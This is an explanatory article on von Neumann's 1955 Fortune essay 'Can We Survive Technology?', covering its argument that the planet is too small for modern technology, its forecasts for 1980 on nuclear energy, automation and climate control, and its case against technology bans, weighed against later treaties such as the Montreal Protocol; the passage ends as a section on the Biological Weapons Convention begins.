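# Von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955)

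## The 1955 essay and its argument that technology has outgrown the Earth

John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* is a short essay on the dangers of technological progress, published in the American business magazine Fortune in June 1955. Von Neumann, a mathematician and then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the world was in a "rapidly maturing crisis" because the environment for technological progress had become "both undersized and underorganized". By "undersized" he meant that the Earth is too small for the effects modern technology can produce, and by "underorganized" that it is divided among too many rival states. He used this diagnosis to make forecasts about energy, automation and climate control up to 1980, and to argue that bans on dangerous technologies would fail.

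The essay opens with the phrase "the great globe itself", quoted without a source. It comes from the fourth act of Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, where the magician Prospero breaks off a show of spirits and tells his audience that towers, palaces, temples and the globe itself will one day dissolve as the spirits did. Von Neumann used the phrase again near the end, more literally, when he wrote that the effects people were beginning to produce were of the same order of magnitude as the globe.

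### Von Neumann and Fortune in 1955

Few people had worked more closely with the technologies the essay discusses. Von Neumann came from Budapest, joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1933, and had advised the American armed forces since 1940. Fortune described him to its readers as a man of "constructive pessimism" and credited one of his computers, the MANIAC, with a key role in building the hydrogen bomb. In 1950 he, the meteorologist Jule Charney and several colleagues used a computer to produce the first numerical weather forecasts, which calculate the coming weather from the equations of fluid motion. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had also written the founding book of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide.

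His government post was new. On 23 October 1954 the White House announced his appointment to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of American nuclear weapons and reactors (Physics Today, *Atomic Energy Commission*, 1954). By then he had led an Air Force panel code-named the Teapot Committee. According to the National Park Service's account of the arms race, the panel's task was to judge what the hydrogen bomb meant for long-range missiles and whether the Soviet Union might be ahead. In February 1954 the panel recommended that the Air Force speed up its work on the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) because the new warheads were becoming light enough for a missile to carry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*. In the essay, which does not mention missiles, von Neumann told Fortune's readers that weapons had outpaced every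 plausible defence, sixteen months after he had urged his government to speed up work on the weapon that would be hardest of all to defend against.

The Cold War had just become a contest in hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the United States exploded one in the Pacific in March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the bomb's designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

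Fortune wanted the essay for a series on America in 1980 that marked the magazine's twenty-fifth anniversary. The other contributors included David Sarnoff, the chairman of the electronics company RCA; the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson; the union leader George Meany; and Chief Justice Earl Warren (Morson and Schapiro, 2015, *The Fabulous Future?*). According to Time, Warren's piece came out in November 1955, so the series ran for months. Fortune then collected the articles in a book, *The Fabulous Future*. Morson and Schapiro date the book to 1955, but Yarrow dates it to 1956 in *Fifty years ago, America's future was limitless. So what happened to optimism?*

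The series was optimistic, as the title of the collected book, *The Fabulous Future*, suggests. Yarrow quotes Stevenson on "the most extraordinary growth any nation or civilization has ever experienced" and Meany on living standards that would never stop rising. Kirkus Reviews found the collection solid but said it looked forward "in terms of the status quo". Ellenberg (2025), in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age*, singles out von Neumann's article as the one that was different. This is a fair description of its tone, though the playwright Robert Sherwood also wrote about war for the series and argued that peace no longer had any alternative. Morson and Schapiro complain that the contributors mostly extended current trends in straight lines and expected more progress, faster. Von Neumann also extended current trends, but his essay differed in claiming that one of them, the growth in technology's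 reach, was about to hit a physical limit. Above the article, Fortune described the globe as "dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable".

### Speed, area and time

Von Neumann began by observing that the industrial revolution had, at every stage, supplied more and cheaper energy, more and easier control over what people do, and more and faster communication. Each of these made the other two more effective. Railways illustrate this, though the example is not his. Coal drives the train, the telegraph carries reports of its position, and signals let many trains share a line at speeds that would otherwise be unsafe.

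Together these improvements sped up large operations in industry, trade, politics and migration. Von Neumann argued that the added speed mostly extended the area these operations covered rather than shortening the time they took. Human reaction times, habits and other physiological and psychological factors fix most time scales, and machines don't change them. People therefore spent the time they were used to spending and covered more ground in it. As a result, the political, economic and cultural units that any one operation affected grew larger.

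The following figures illustrate this step but are not from the essay. Suppose a government or trading house can wait one month for its orders to take effect, however fast its messengers move. At 40 km a day, they travel 1,200 km, and a circle of that radius covers a little under 1 percent of the Earth's surface. At 400 km a day, the pace of a slow steamship, they travel 12,000 km, and the circle covers about 65 percent. A tenfold increase in speed therefore increases the area more than seventyfold.

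That exchange cannot go on indefinitely. The farthest point on Earth from any starting place is about 20,000 km away, half the distance round the planet. The journey takes 500 days at 40 km a day and about 22 hours at 900 km/h, the speed of a jet airliner. Once an operation can reach the farthest point within the time people allow for it, more speed cannot extend its area any further. It can only shorten the time, which between enemies leaves the other side less time to respond. The ICBM shortened that time almost to the limit. It could deliver a warhead thousands of miles away in minutes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) puts it, and there was no defence against it.

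The same calculations suggest that the limit has no single date. If an operation may take a month, a ship that covers 670 km a day can reach anywhere on the globe, and fast liners could do that before 1914. If the operation must finish within a day, the whole globe came within range only with jet aircraft. Von Neumann was also imprecise about the chronology. He traced some phases of the crisis back to 1914, said that it had been developing visibly in the 1940s, and wrote in 1955 that the limit was "now being reached, or at least closely approached".

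Von Neumann argued that room for expansion had served as a "safety factor" that sustained the industrial revolution from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth. He called this room geographical and political *Lebensraum*, German for "living space". Industry kept finding new territory and political integration kept widening, which made it possible to absorb the tensions that progress created. In his view, the finite size of the Earth ended this expansion. He therefore attributed the crisis to technology's relation to geography and political organization, rather than to accidents or human errors.

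This is the weakest part of the argument. Von Neumann named no specific tension that expansion had relieved, and expansion itself started many wars. The territory was also not spare land to the people who already lived there. Bostrom suggests that, for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, one could regard the European inventions behind ocean travel and overseas conquest as a technology that destroyed their civilizations. The safety factor protected the industrial countries, partly by harming other people. A narrower claim does hold up. As long as technology reached only part of the world, a disaster in one region could leave the rest untouched, but that protection ends when every region is within range of every other.

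### The military evidence

Von Neumann thought the limit had first appeared in war. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were inadequate as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major reverse without collapsing. He gave no examples, but France fell in six weeks in 1940, while the Soviet Union lost an area larger than France in 1941 and fought on, because it had room to retreat and time to move its factories. He added that after 1945, better aircraft and communications alone might have made any country too small, including Russia, and that nuclear weapons "merely" brought the development to its climax.

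He then argued that surprise had become more dangerous. In the First World War, people said that the admiral commanding the British battle fleet could lose the empire in one afternoon, a remark that goes back to Winston Churchill, who said it of Admiral Jellicoe in slightly different words. But navies changed slowly then, and an admiral had a fair idea of what he would meet. In 1955, a minor invention or a feint in nuclear weaponry might settle a war before the other side could devise an answer. To show how exposed existing nations would soon be, von Neumann asked his readers to imagine a country no bigger than Manhattan that had to fight against the weapons of 1900. Manhattan is about 21 km long and less than 4 km wide, so the artillery of 1900 could fire across it, and its defenders would have had nowhere to retreat.

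These examples mix a shortage of space with a shortage of time, and the two call for different remedies. A larger Earth, or larger countries, would help a state absorb a blow, but would not help it against an enemy that invents faster than the state can adapt. In "Defense in Atomic War", a short piece printed near the essay in his collected works, von Neumann discussed only the shortage of time. He warned that even if an enemy has only fifty possible tricks and each has a counter, this will not be enough unless the defender can meet the tricks with the right counters "almost at the very instant they occur". Human reaction time, which in the economy had caused faster technology to extend its reach, left the defender in war too slow to respond.

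Von Neumann then turned to the politics these weapons had produced. He saw "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium" between the United States and the Soviet Union because both had so much destructive power. Every other country, including possible neutrals, was defenceless in the ordinary sense and could at best acquire destructive weapons of its own, as Britain was doing. Non-European nationalism had recently become effective, which complicated matters further. He observed that such conditions would normally have led to war in any recent century, but thought it "presumptuous" to say firmly whether they would do so before 1980.

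### Whether a small planet is dangerous without divided rule

All this evidence concerns fights between states, so calling the Earth "undersized" might just be a dramatic way of calling it "underorganized". If one government ruled the whole Earth, its missiles would have no foreign target, even though the planet would be no larger.

Bostrom's work helps to separate the two. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology civilization becomes extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing harm, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He uses examples to distinguish the ways this could happen. In "safe first strike", whoever attacks first gains a decisive advantage, so mutual fear can push both sides into war. This danger arises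 only between rivals. In "worse global warming", a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to ruin. The size of the planet matters more in this case, because everyone shares one atmosphere, but a strong enough common authority could still stop the damage.

In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, by contrast, a physics experiment destroys the planet even though everyone concerned had coordinated properly and judged the risk worth taking. World government would not have helped, but a second inhabited planet would have. In "easy nukes", where any individual can build a nuclear bomb from common materials, a world government would also fail unless it could watch every workshop. Bostrom therefore writes of anarchy among individuals as well as among states, while von Neumann's "underorganized" covers only relations between states.

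The Earth's small size is enough by itself to make a global accident dangerous. The danger of war requires both a small planet, where countries are within reach of each other's weapons, and political division, which gives them a motive to fight. Von Neumann's adjectives "undersized" and "underorganized" describe different problems, but nearly all his evidence in this part of the essay is about war, where the two problems combine.

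Von Neumann wrote as if both components of the safety factor, new territory and wider political integration, had reached the same limit, which leaves a gap in his reasoning. Territory is limited by the size of the Earth, but integration could continue until there was a single world state, and in 1955 that was a long way off. If integration had stalled, the causes were political: the hostility between the two blocs, and the nationalism that was breaking up the European empires. The United Nations had 60 member states when the essay appeared and has had 193 since 2011, in large part because of decolonization. The size of the Earth explains why the world came to need more organization than it had, but not why that organization failed to develop.

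### Deterrence and the odds of nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though von Neumann had doubts about the balance between the superpowers. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe the balance became stable around the mid-1960s, when both sides had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive a surprise attack and hit back. Before that, American war plans leaned much further towards striking first in a crisis.

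Such forces replaced defence with the threat of retaliation. They did not restore the time or space needed to defend a country, but that threat still works with only a few minutes' warning, provided the weapons survive. Von Neumann leaves this possibility out of the essay, which is curious for a founder of game theory. His military argument goes directly from the failure of defence to instability, as if a state that cannot protect its territory has nothing else to rely on.

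The arrangement nevertheless depended on geographical space, which von Neumann said was running out. Missile submarines made retaliation credible because the oceans were too large for an attacker to find them all. How well the oceans hid them is open to question. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where each one was. Bostrom adds that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones now threaten deterrence again, especially for states with small arsenals.

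Maintaining the equilibrium took constant and dangerous work, so it was not "passive," the word von Neumann had used. The two sides had accumulated some 70,000 warheads by 1986. For a time the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and raised the risk of an accident or an unauthorized attack. Hardened silos protected one side's missiles, but large numbers of those missiles threatened the other side with a first strike.

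How likely the superpowers were to fight a nuclear war remains in dispute, and Bostrom gives the range of views in a note. At the high end, Carl Lundgren used a record of near misses to estimate in 2013 that the superpowers had a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy believed in hindsight that the Cuban missile crisis alone had carried a chance of war between one in three and one in two. At the low end, the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller argue that the probability was very low throughout. Waltz thinks the weapons themselves prevented war because no leader can mistake how destructive a nuclear war would be, which directly contradicts von Neumann. Mueller thinks the weapons made little difference because the major powers no longer wanted to fight large wars anyway.

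Survival is weak evidence about how great the danger was. As an illustration, if the risk of nuclear war was about 1.6 percent a year from the first Soviet bomb in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, the chance of getting through those 42 years without a war was 50 percent. If the risk was 0.1 percent a year, that chance was about 96 percent. The absence of a war therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one, which is too little to overturn a strong prior view on either side.

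The argument therefore depends on how one interprets the near misses. Someone who treats each crisis or false alarm as a random chance of war will add up the risks, as Lundgren did, and conclude that the total is large. But if leaders grow more careful as war comes closer, the same incidents are evidence that their caution works. Kennedy's estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that the risk is low, since he was one of the people exercising that caution and did not consider it reliable.

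## What von Neumann forecast for 1980 and what happened

Von Neumann thought the danger would outlast the quarrel with the Soviet Union. He therefore assumed that "all will go reasonably well for the moment" and set out what technology might bring by 1980. His account of automation has proved the most accurate, while his hopes for cheap energy were not met. He got much of the climate physics right but expected people to change the climate deliberately, which so far they have done only unintentionally.

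### Energy

Von Neumann wrote that reactors were close to competing with coal and oil in the United States and might already be cheaper in countries where fuel cost more. He was sure that a decade of large-scale industrial effort would greatly improve their economics, because engineers had been building reactors for only about fifteen years and had spent most of that time making plutonium for bombs.

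Von Neumann did not expect fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, to remain the main source of nuclear energy. He thought industry might in the long run turn to "other and still more abundant modes". He evidently meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers stars. The essay does not use the word, perhaps because the American fusion programme was still secret in June 1955. He also expected engineers to stop using reactors to boil water for steam turbines, a practice he compared to building the first cars in the shape of buggies. He therefore suggested that "a few decades hence energy may be free", with coal and oil serving mainly as raw materials for the chemical industry. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had raised a similar hope nine months earlier when he told science writers that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter".

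For about twenty years the forecast for reactors looked sound. Utilities ordered dozens of them in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and by 1980 nuclear power supplied roughly 8 percent of the world's electricity. But construction was already taking longer and costing more, and American orders had dried up even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nuclear power's share peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996 and had fallen to 9.0 percent by 2025, close to its 1980 level, according to World Nuclear Industry Status Report figures published by RenewEconomy. The share fell because the world's total electricity supply grew faster than nuclear output, which reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the *Executive Summary* (2026) of the World Nuclear Association, a trade body.

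Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant and borrowing the money to do it, so even free uranium would barely lower the price. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners finished at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. The reactors have a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts, and if they run 90 percent of the time, they generate about 17.5 million megawatt-hours a year. If the owners pay 7 percent of the $35 billion each year in interest and repayments, construction adds about 14 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour.

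The World Nuclear Association calls it cost-effective to keep reactors running once they have paid off their construction debts. New plants compare much worse with solar and wind, which Brinkman (2025), in *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline*, describes as "much cheaper". He writes for a group that campaigns against nuclear power, but the Vogtle figures support the same conclusion.

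No other source has made energy free either. Coal still generated 34 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, more than any other source, according to International Energy Agency figures in GreentechLead's *Renewables and Nuclear Hit 43% of Global Power Mix in 2025*. Household electricity prices have risen faster than incomes in many countries since 2019, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*.

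Fusion is still experimental. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel target and got 3.15 megajoules out, the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, from the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, points out that none of the power reactors that started up in 2025 was a fusion reactor. Commercial fission reactors still generate electricity by making steam.

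### Automation

Von Neumann had helped to design the machines he described in his discussion of automation. He traced automatic control back to the governor that regulated the speed of James Watt's steam engine. Electrical switching had since given it a new basis, he explained, first with telephone relays, then with vacuum tubes and now with solid-state devices. An aircraft might already carry a thousand tubes. Some machines held up to 10,000 tubes, up to five times as many semiconductor crystals and possibly more than 100,000 magnetic cores. They performed many millions of operations a second with "only a few errors per day or week".

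A magnetic core stores one bit, so 100,000 of them hold about 12 kilobytes, less than a short text document takes up today. The reliability was more impressive. A machine that performs 5 million operations a second performs 432 billion in a day, so five errors a day would be one in about 86 billion operations.

Von Neumann forecast that computers would spread from science and accounting to industrial process control and to "logistical, economic, and other planning". In 1959 Texaco put a computer in control of a unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and in the 1960s airlines began to book seats by computer. By 1980 both uses were routine. He was also right about solid-state devices, since manufacturers had largely switched from tubes to transistors by the early 1960s.

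In "Defense in Atomic War" von Neumann estimated that computing capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a rate that gives about a thousandfold increase in ten years. Individual machines then improved a little more slowly, doubling in speed about every eighteen months. The IBM 704 of 1955 could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second, and the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 had a peak speed of 160 million operations a second.

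The essay does not discuss machines that think or act for themselves. The actions it describes are "regulated" and "preplanned", and the machines calculate, control and plan for the people who run them. Von Neumann was interested in the subject but kept it out of the Fortune article. He had lectured on machines that could build copies of themselves, and he spent part of his last year on a book comparing the computer with the brain.

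### Sunlight, carbon dioxide and volcanic dust

Von Neumann's boldest forecast was climate control. He reasoned that although nobody can change the Sun's output, the climate depends on how much solar energy the Earth keeps, which "delicate influences" can alter. About 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the whole globe, day and night. Clouds, ice, dust and bright land reflect about 30 percent of it. The Earth absorbs the other 240 watts or so and warms until it gives off the same amount as infrared radiation.

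If the share of sunlight the Earth reflects rises from 30 to 31 percent, the Earth absorbs 3.4 watts less per square meter and cools until it radiates that much less. Radiation varies with the fourth power of temperature, so a cooling of about 1 °C is enough. Feedbacks such as spreading ice and drier air then more than double the cooling. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the outgoing infrared, so the surface must warm until the planet loses heat as fast as it gains it.

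Von Neumann wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already account for about one degree Fahrenheit (0.56 °C) of warming. This was too high for 1955. In modern temperature records, the 1950s were about 0.3 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, and the ten-year average did not pass his figure until the 1980s. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the world by 1.37 °C by 2025 and was adding 0.27 °C a decade. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) gives the measured temperature for that year, which includes natural variation, as 1.43 ± 0.13 °C above the same baseline.

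His evidence for cooling was the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, in Indonesia. He wrote that if its dust had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have lowered the world's temperature by six degrees Fahrenheit (3.3 °C), and that five such eruptions would probably have done the same. According to Nautilus, average summer temperatures outside the tropics fell by only 0.6 °C after the eruption and did not return to normal until 1888. Most of that cooling came from sulphur, which forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight, and dust contributed little.

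The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided a better measurement. It released about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the haze circled the Earth in about three weeks. Self, Zhao and colleagues report in *The Atmospheric Impact of the 1991 Mount Pinatubo Eruption* that the Northern Hemisphere cooled by up to 0.5 or 0.6 °C, equivalent to a loss of 4 watts per square metre. The cooling stayed small because the haze thinned within a few years, long before the oceans had adjusted to the weaker sunlight.

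Four watts is also roughly what a doubling of carbon dioxide adds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expects a doubling to warm the world by about 1.8 °C over several decades and by about 3 °C in the end. A Pinatubo haze that never cleared would therefore cool the world by roughly 2 °C in fifteen years and 3 °C eventually. Von Neumann's 3.3 °C is too much for fifteen years but on the right scale.

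He also estimated that the last ice age was 15 °F (8.3 °C) colder than the present. The IPCC's range is now 5 to 7 °C. All three of his figures are too high, by up to about a factor of two, but correcting the ice age figure strengthens his case. If only 6 °C separates the present climate from one with ice sheets over half of North America, a change of 1 or 2 °C matters more than he supposed.

### Prediction and chaos

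Von Neumann thought that the main obstacle to climate control was predicting its effects in detail, and that science would soon overcome it. He had good reason to think so. His own group's forecasts of 1950 had shown that a computer could use the equations of the atmosphere to calculate how the weather would change. The American government began regular computer forecasts in May 1955, and Norman Phillips, a colleague at Princeton, was working on the first computer simulation of the atmosphere's general circulation. The physicist Freeman Dyson later recalled a talk in which von Neumann divided the atmosphere's processes into stable ones, which meteorologists would predict, and unstable ones, which they would control with small, well-timed pushes.

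Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the flaw in this. In 1961 he restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave three decimal places where the computer had stored six. The new run matched the old one at first, then diverged until the two had nothing in common. In 1963 he published a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below, consisting of three short equations, that showed the same sensitivity to small differences, which mathematicians now call chaos.

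Small errors in a chaotic forecast grow by repeated doubling. If they double every two days, halving the error in today's measurements adds two days of useful forecast, and a thousandfold improvement adds only about twenty. The real gain is smaller because the smallest disturbances grow fastest, and the practical limit for day-to-day weather forecasts is about two weeks. An unstable atmosphere responds to small pushes, as von Neumann supposed, but nobody can work out far ahead which push will lead to which storm. He had hoped hurricanes could be "corrected or at least depressed". The American government tried to weaken them by cloud seeding in Project Stormfury from 1962 to 1983, but never showed that it worked.

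Climate is the average and range of weather over decades, and it depends much less than weather does on starting conditions. Nobody can say now whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July next year, but July there will be warmer than January. The eruption of Pinatubo tested climate models, which predicted the resulting cooling "with a reasonable degree of accuracy", according to Self and colleagues.

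Chaos still matters for particular regions and seasons. Polvani and Camargo (2020), in *Scant evidence for a volcanically forced winter warming over Eurasia*, describe an experiment that ran the same models many times with the same volcanic haze and only minute differences at the start. The simulated winters over Europe and northern Asia differed vastly. Influential studies from the 1990s had attributed warm Eurasian winters to eruptions, but Polvani and Camargo conclude that the warm winters after Krakatoa and Pinatubo very probably had nothing to do with the volcanoes. A government that tried to cool the planet could therefore forecast the global average temperature with some confidence, but it would struggle to prove to a neighbouring country that it had not caused a particular terrible winter.

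### Rainmaking in war and plans to dim the Sun

Von Neumann warned of "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined" and predicted that people would exploit climate control once it became possible. During the Vietnam War, from 1967 to 1972, the United States flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and wash out the roads. It is unclear how much extra rain the missions produced.

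After the press and the Senate exposed the operation, the superpowers negotiated the Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977. Its parties promise one another not to make hostile use of environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", but the treaty does not restrict peaceful uses. Nobody is known to have attacked an enemy's climate, as opposed to its weather. According to *Beyond the Ban*, from the non-profit group SRM360, peaceful cloud seeding is now ordinary and has been used for decades in several American states and dozens of countries.

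Nobody has yet deliberately cooled the planet. In the most studied method, aircraft would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, imitating the eruption of Krakatoa. Von Neumann thought that changing the climate by darkening ice would take about as much investment as building a railway system. That estimate now looks too high for stratospheric particles: Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year for its first fifteen years. The actual releases are tiny. Make Sunsets, an American company that launches balloons, has disclosed releasing about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide and was still launching in February 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The eruption of Pinatubo released about 170 million times as much.

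Funding for solar geoengineering research is growing quickly. The American-Israeli company Stardust Solutions has raised $75 million, more than any single government or philanthropy has contributed, according to SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*. Stardust is developing particles of silica and calcium carbonate and reportedly has no current plans for outdoor tests. ARIA, a British government research agency, has a £56.8 million programme. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) called the summit "purposeful, if hesitant".

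The politics resemble what von Neumann feared. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for a strategic edge while rules lag behind. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. None produced an agreed framework, and the players bargained more over sovereignty and strategic advantage than over the climate. Role-play with 35 people is weak evidence of what states would do, although real negotiators would have more at stake and so more reason to refuse a deal. The researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) finds it unlikely that a rogue actor will take over the climate alone, so that common fear may be exaggerated.

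### Which forecasts the argument needs

Von Neumann's general argument is that technology now affects the whole Earth while each government rules only part of it. This argument depends little on free energy. He expected free energy to speed up transport, but airliners in 2026 fly no faster than the first American jets did in 1958. Even without free energy, missiles, trade and data networks have brought countries within one another's reach.

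Von Neumann's forecast of climate control matters more because he used it for his strongest claim. He thought it would tie nations together even more closely than the threat of nuclear or other war might already have done. Accidental warming has since done much of what he expected from deliberate control, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever people burn coal, and no country can keep the effect out. He knew about this warming in 1955, but he cited it as a sign that people could learn to control the climate and never listed it among the dangers.

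Accidental warming differs from the deliberate climate control that von Neumann wrongly forecast, because it is slow and no government can aim it at an enemy. It supports his claim that divided states share one atmosphere, but not his claim that anyone able to control the climate will exploit that power. The rainmaking in Laos is still the best evidence for the second claim.

The failed forecasts mainly weaken von Neumann's assumption that technology would keep accelerating faster than politics could adjust. Computing did accelerate, but reactor building, transport and weather control slowed or stalled, and governments had decades to adapt to them.

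Von Neumann warned that most "first guesses" about how technology will change politics and society are wrong. That warning covers his suggestion that climate control would make the troubles of 1955 "seem simple", which is still untested, but it doesn't excuse his forecast of free energy, which was a guess about engineering and prices.

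## Why he rejected bans and cures, and what he proposed instead

Von Neumann called forbidding dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution" because dangerous techniques are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones. Nuclear weapons, he wrote, are extreme members of a family that includes useful ways of releasing energy, and any sound scheme for climate control would depend on knowledge that could also be used for climatic warfare. He added that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilize the world. He thought the danger was "intrinsic" to technological power rather than the result of any one perverse invention.

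Uranium enrichment fits this description closely. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 4 percent and bombs about 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Most of the work comes at the start, when there is the most unwanted material to remove, so reaching 4 percent takes about three-quarters of the work of reaching 90 percent.

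Other technologies fit it less well. Smoke alarms and better sewers save lives but are almost useless to an attacker. Even when peaceful and military uses draw on the same knowledge, a weapon usually requires further steps that have no peaceful use. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may grow the same bacterium, for example, but only the second needs to dry it by the tonne and load it into bombs.

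### Four arguments against prohibition

Von Neumann's broadest argument was that the sciences are too intertwined to suppress one at a time. He thought that in the long run, only ending all technological progress would work. Bostrom agrees that a general halt is unrealistic, and thinks that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he still sees a point in some partial halts. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly justify making nuclear weapons easier to build.

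Von Neumann, who knew official secrecy at first hand, next argued that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". The history of the atomic bomb fits his estimate. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States. According to a history that Bostrom cites, it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Weapons secrets took much longer to reach the public than to reach rival states. The American magazine The Progressive published the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, 28 years after American physicists had worked it out, and its readers still had no way to get the nuclear material. Von Neumann also saw that a ban rewards cheating, since a state that secretly keeps a weapon gains most when its rivals have given theirs up.

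Von Neumann argued that a ban would have to be enforced worldwide, by an authority of great "scope and perfection". States could agree to create such an authority only after settling the rivalries that made the technology dangerous, so it could not be the means of settling them.

He considered his cultural argument the most important. He wrote that restraint on invention contradicts "the whole ethos of the industrial age", and that people would accept it only if the disasters they feared had already happened. Even the world wars had not disillusioned people enough to accept it, since industry recovered vigorously in the worst-hit areas. This forecast about political will allows for people to change their minds after a catastrophe. Bostrom expects the same in his "easy nukes" example, where governments find the will to confiscate ordinary materials only after several cities have burned.

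Von Neumann defined prohibition as a ban on invention, and all four arguments are strongest against that kind of ban. He thought invention and development were hardly separable from scientific inquiry. Governments more often leave inquiry alone and forbid people to make, own or use a particular product. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that societies may ban leaded gasoline or asbestos but do not ban the basic research behind them. Two treaties negotiated after von Neumann's death show how far these narrower bans can go.

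### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful gases for refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but they drift up to the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists foresaw the threat in the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s it had proved far worse than they forecast (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*). In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs, and every country has since ratified it.

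The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that, under current policies, ozone will return to 1980 levels in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes the extra loss to weather and says the recovery remains on track.

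No world government enforced this. The treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and a common fund helps poorer countries comply. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029. The public also did not have to lose faith in technology first, because manufacturers could supply substitutes and people kept their refrigerators.

The ban also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* puts the extra emissions at about 13,000 tonnes a year. If they came from new foam production that lasted ten years, the ozone hole would disappear a few years late. Continuing emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would delay the recovery by well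 over a decade. Because the damage grew with the amount of cheating, the other parties had time to notice and respond. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, where distant instruments can measure them, so the global reach that von Neumann considered so dangerous made this ban easier to police.

The treaty still has gaps. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, because its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research in which these emissions and space debris together delay recovery by up to a decade. Some substitutes for CFCs, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties agreed in 2016 to reduce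 those too. Measured emissions of one of them, HFC-23, still exceed what countries report. The Ozone Secretariat says the parties could not agree at their November 2026 meeting on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It is a better test of von Neumann's case than the ban on CFCs, because people who make germ weapons intend the harm, while the damage CFCs did to ozone was unintended.

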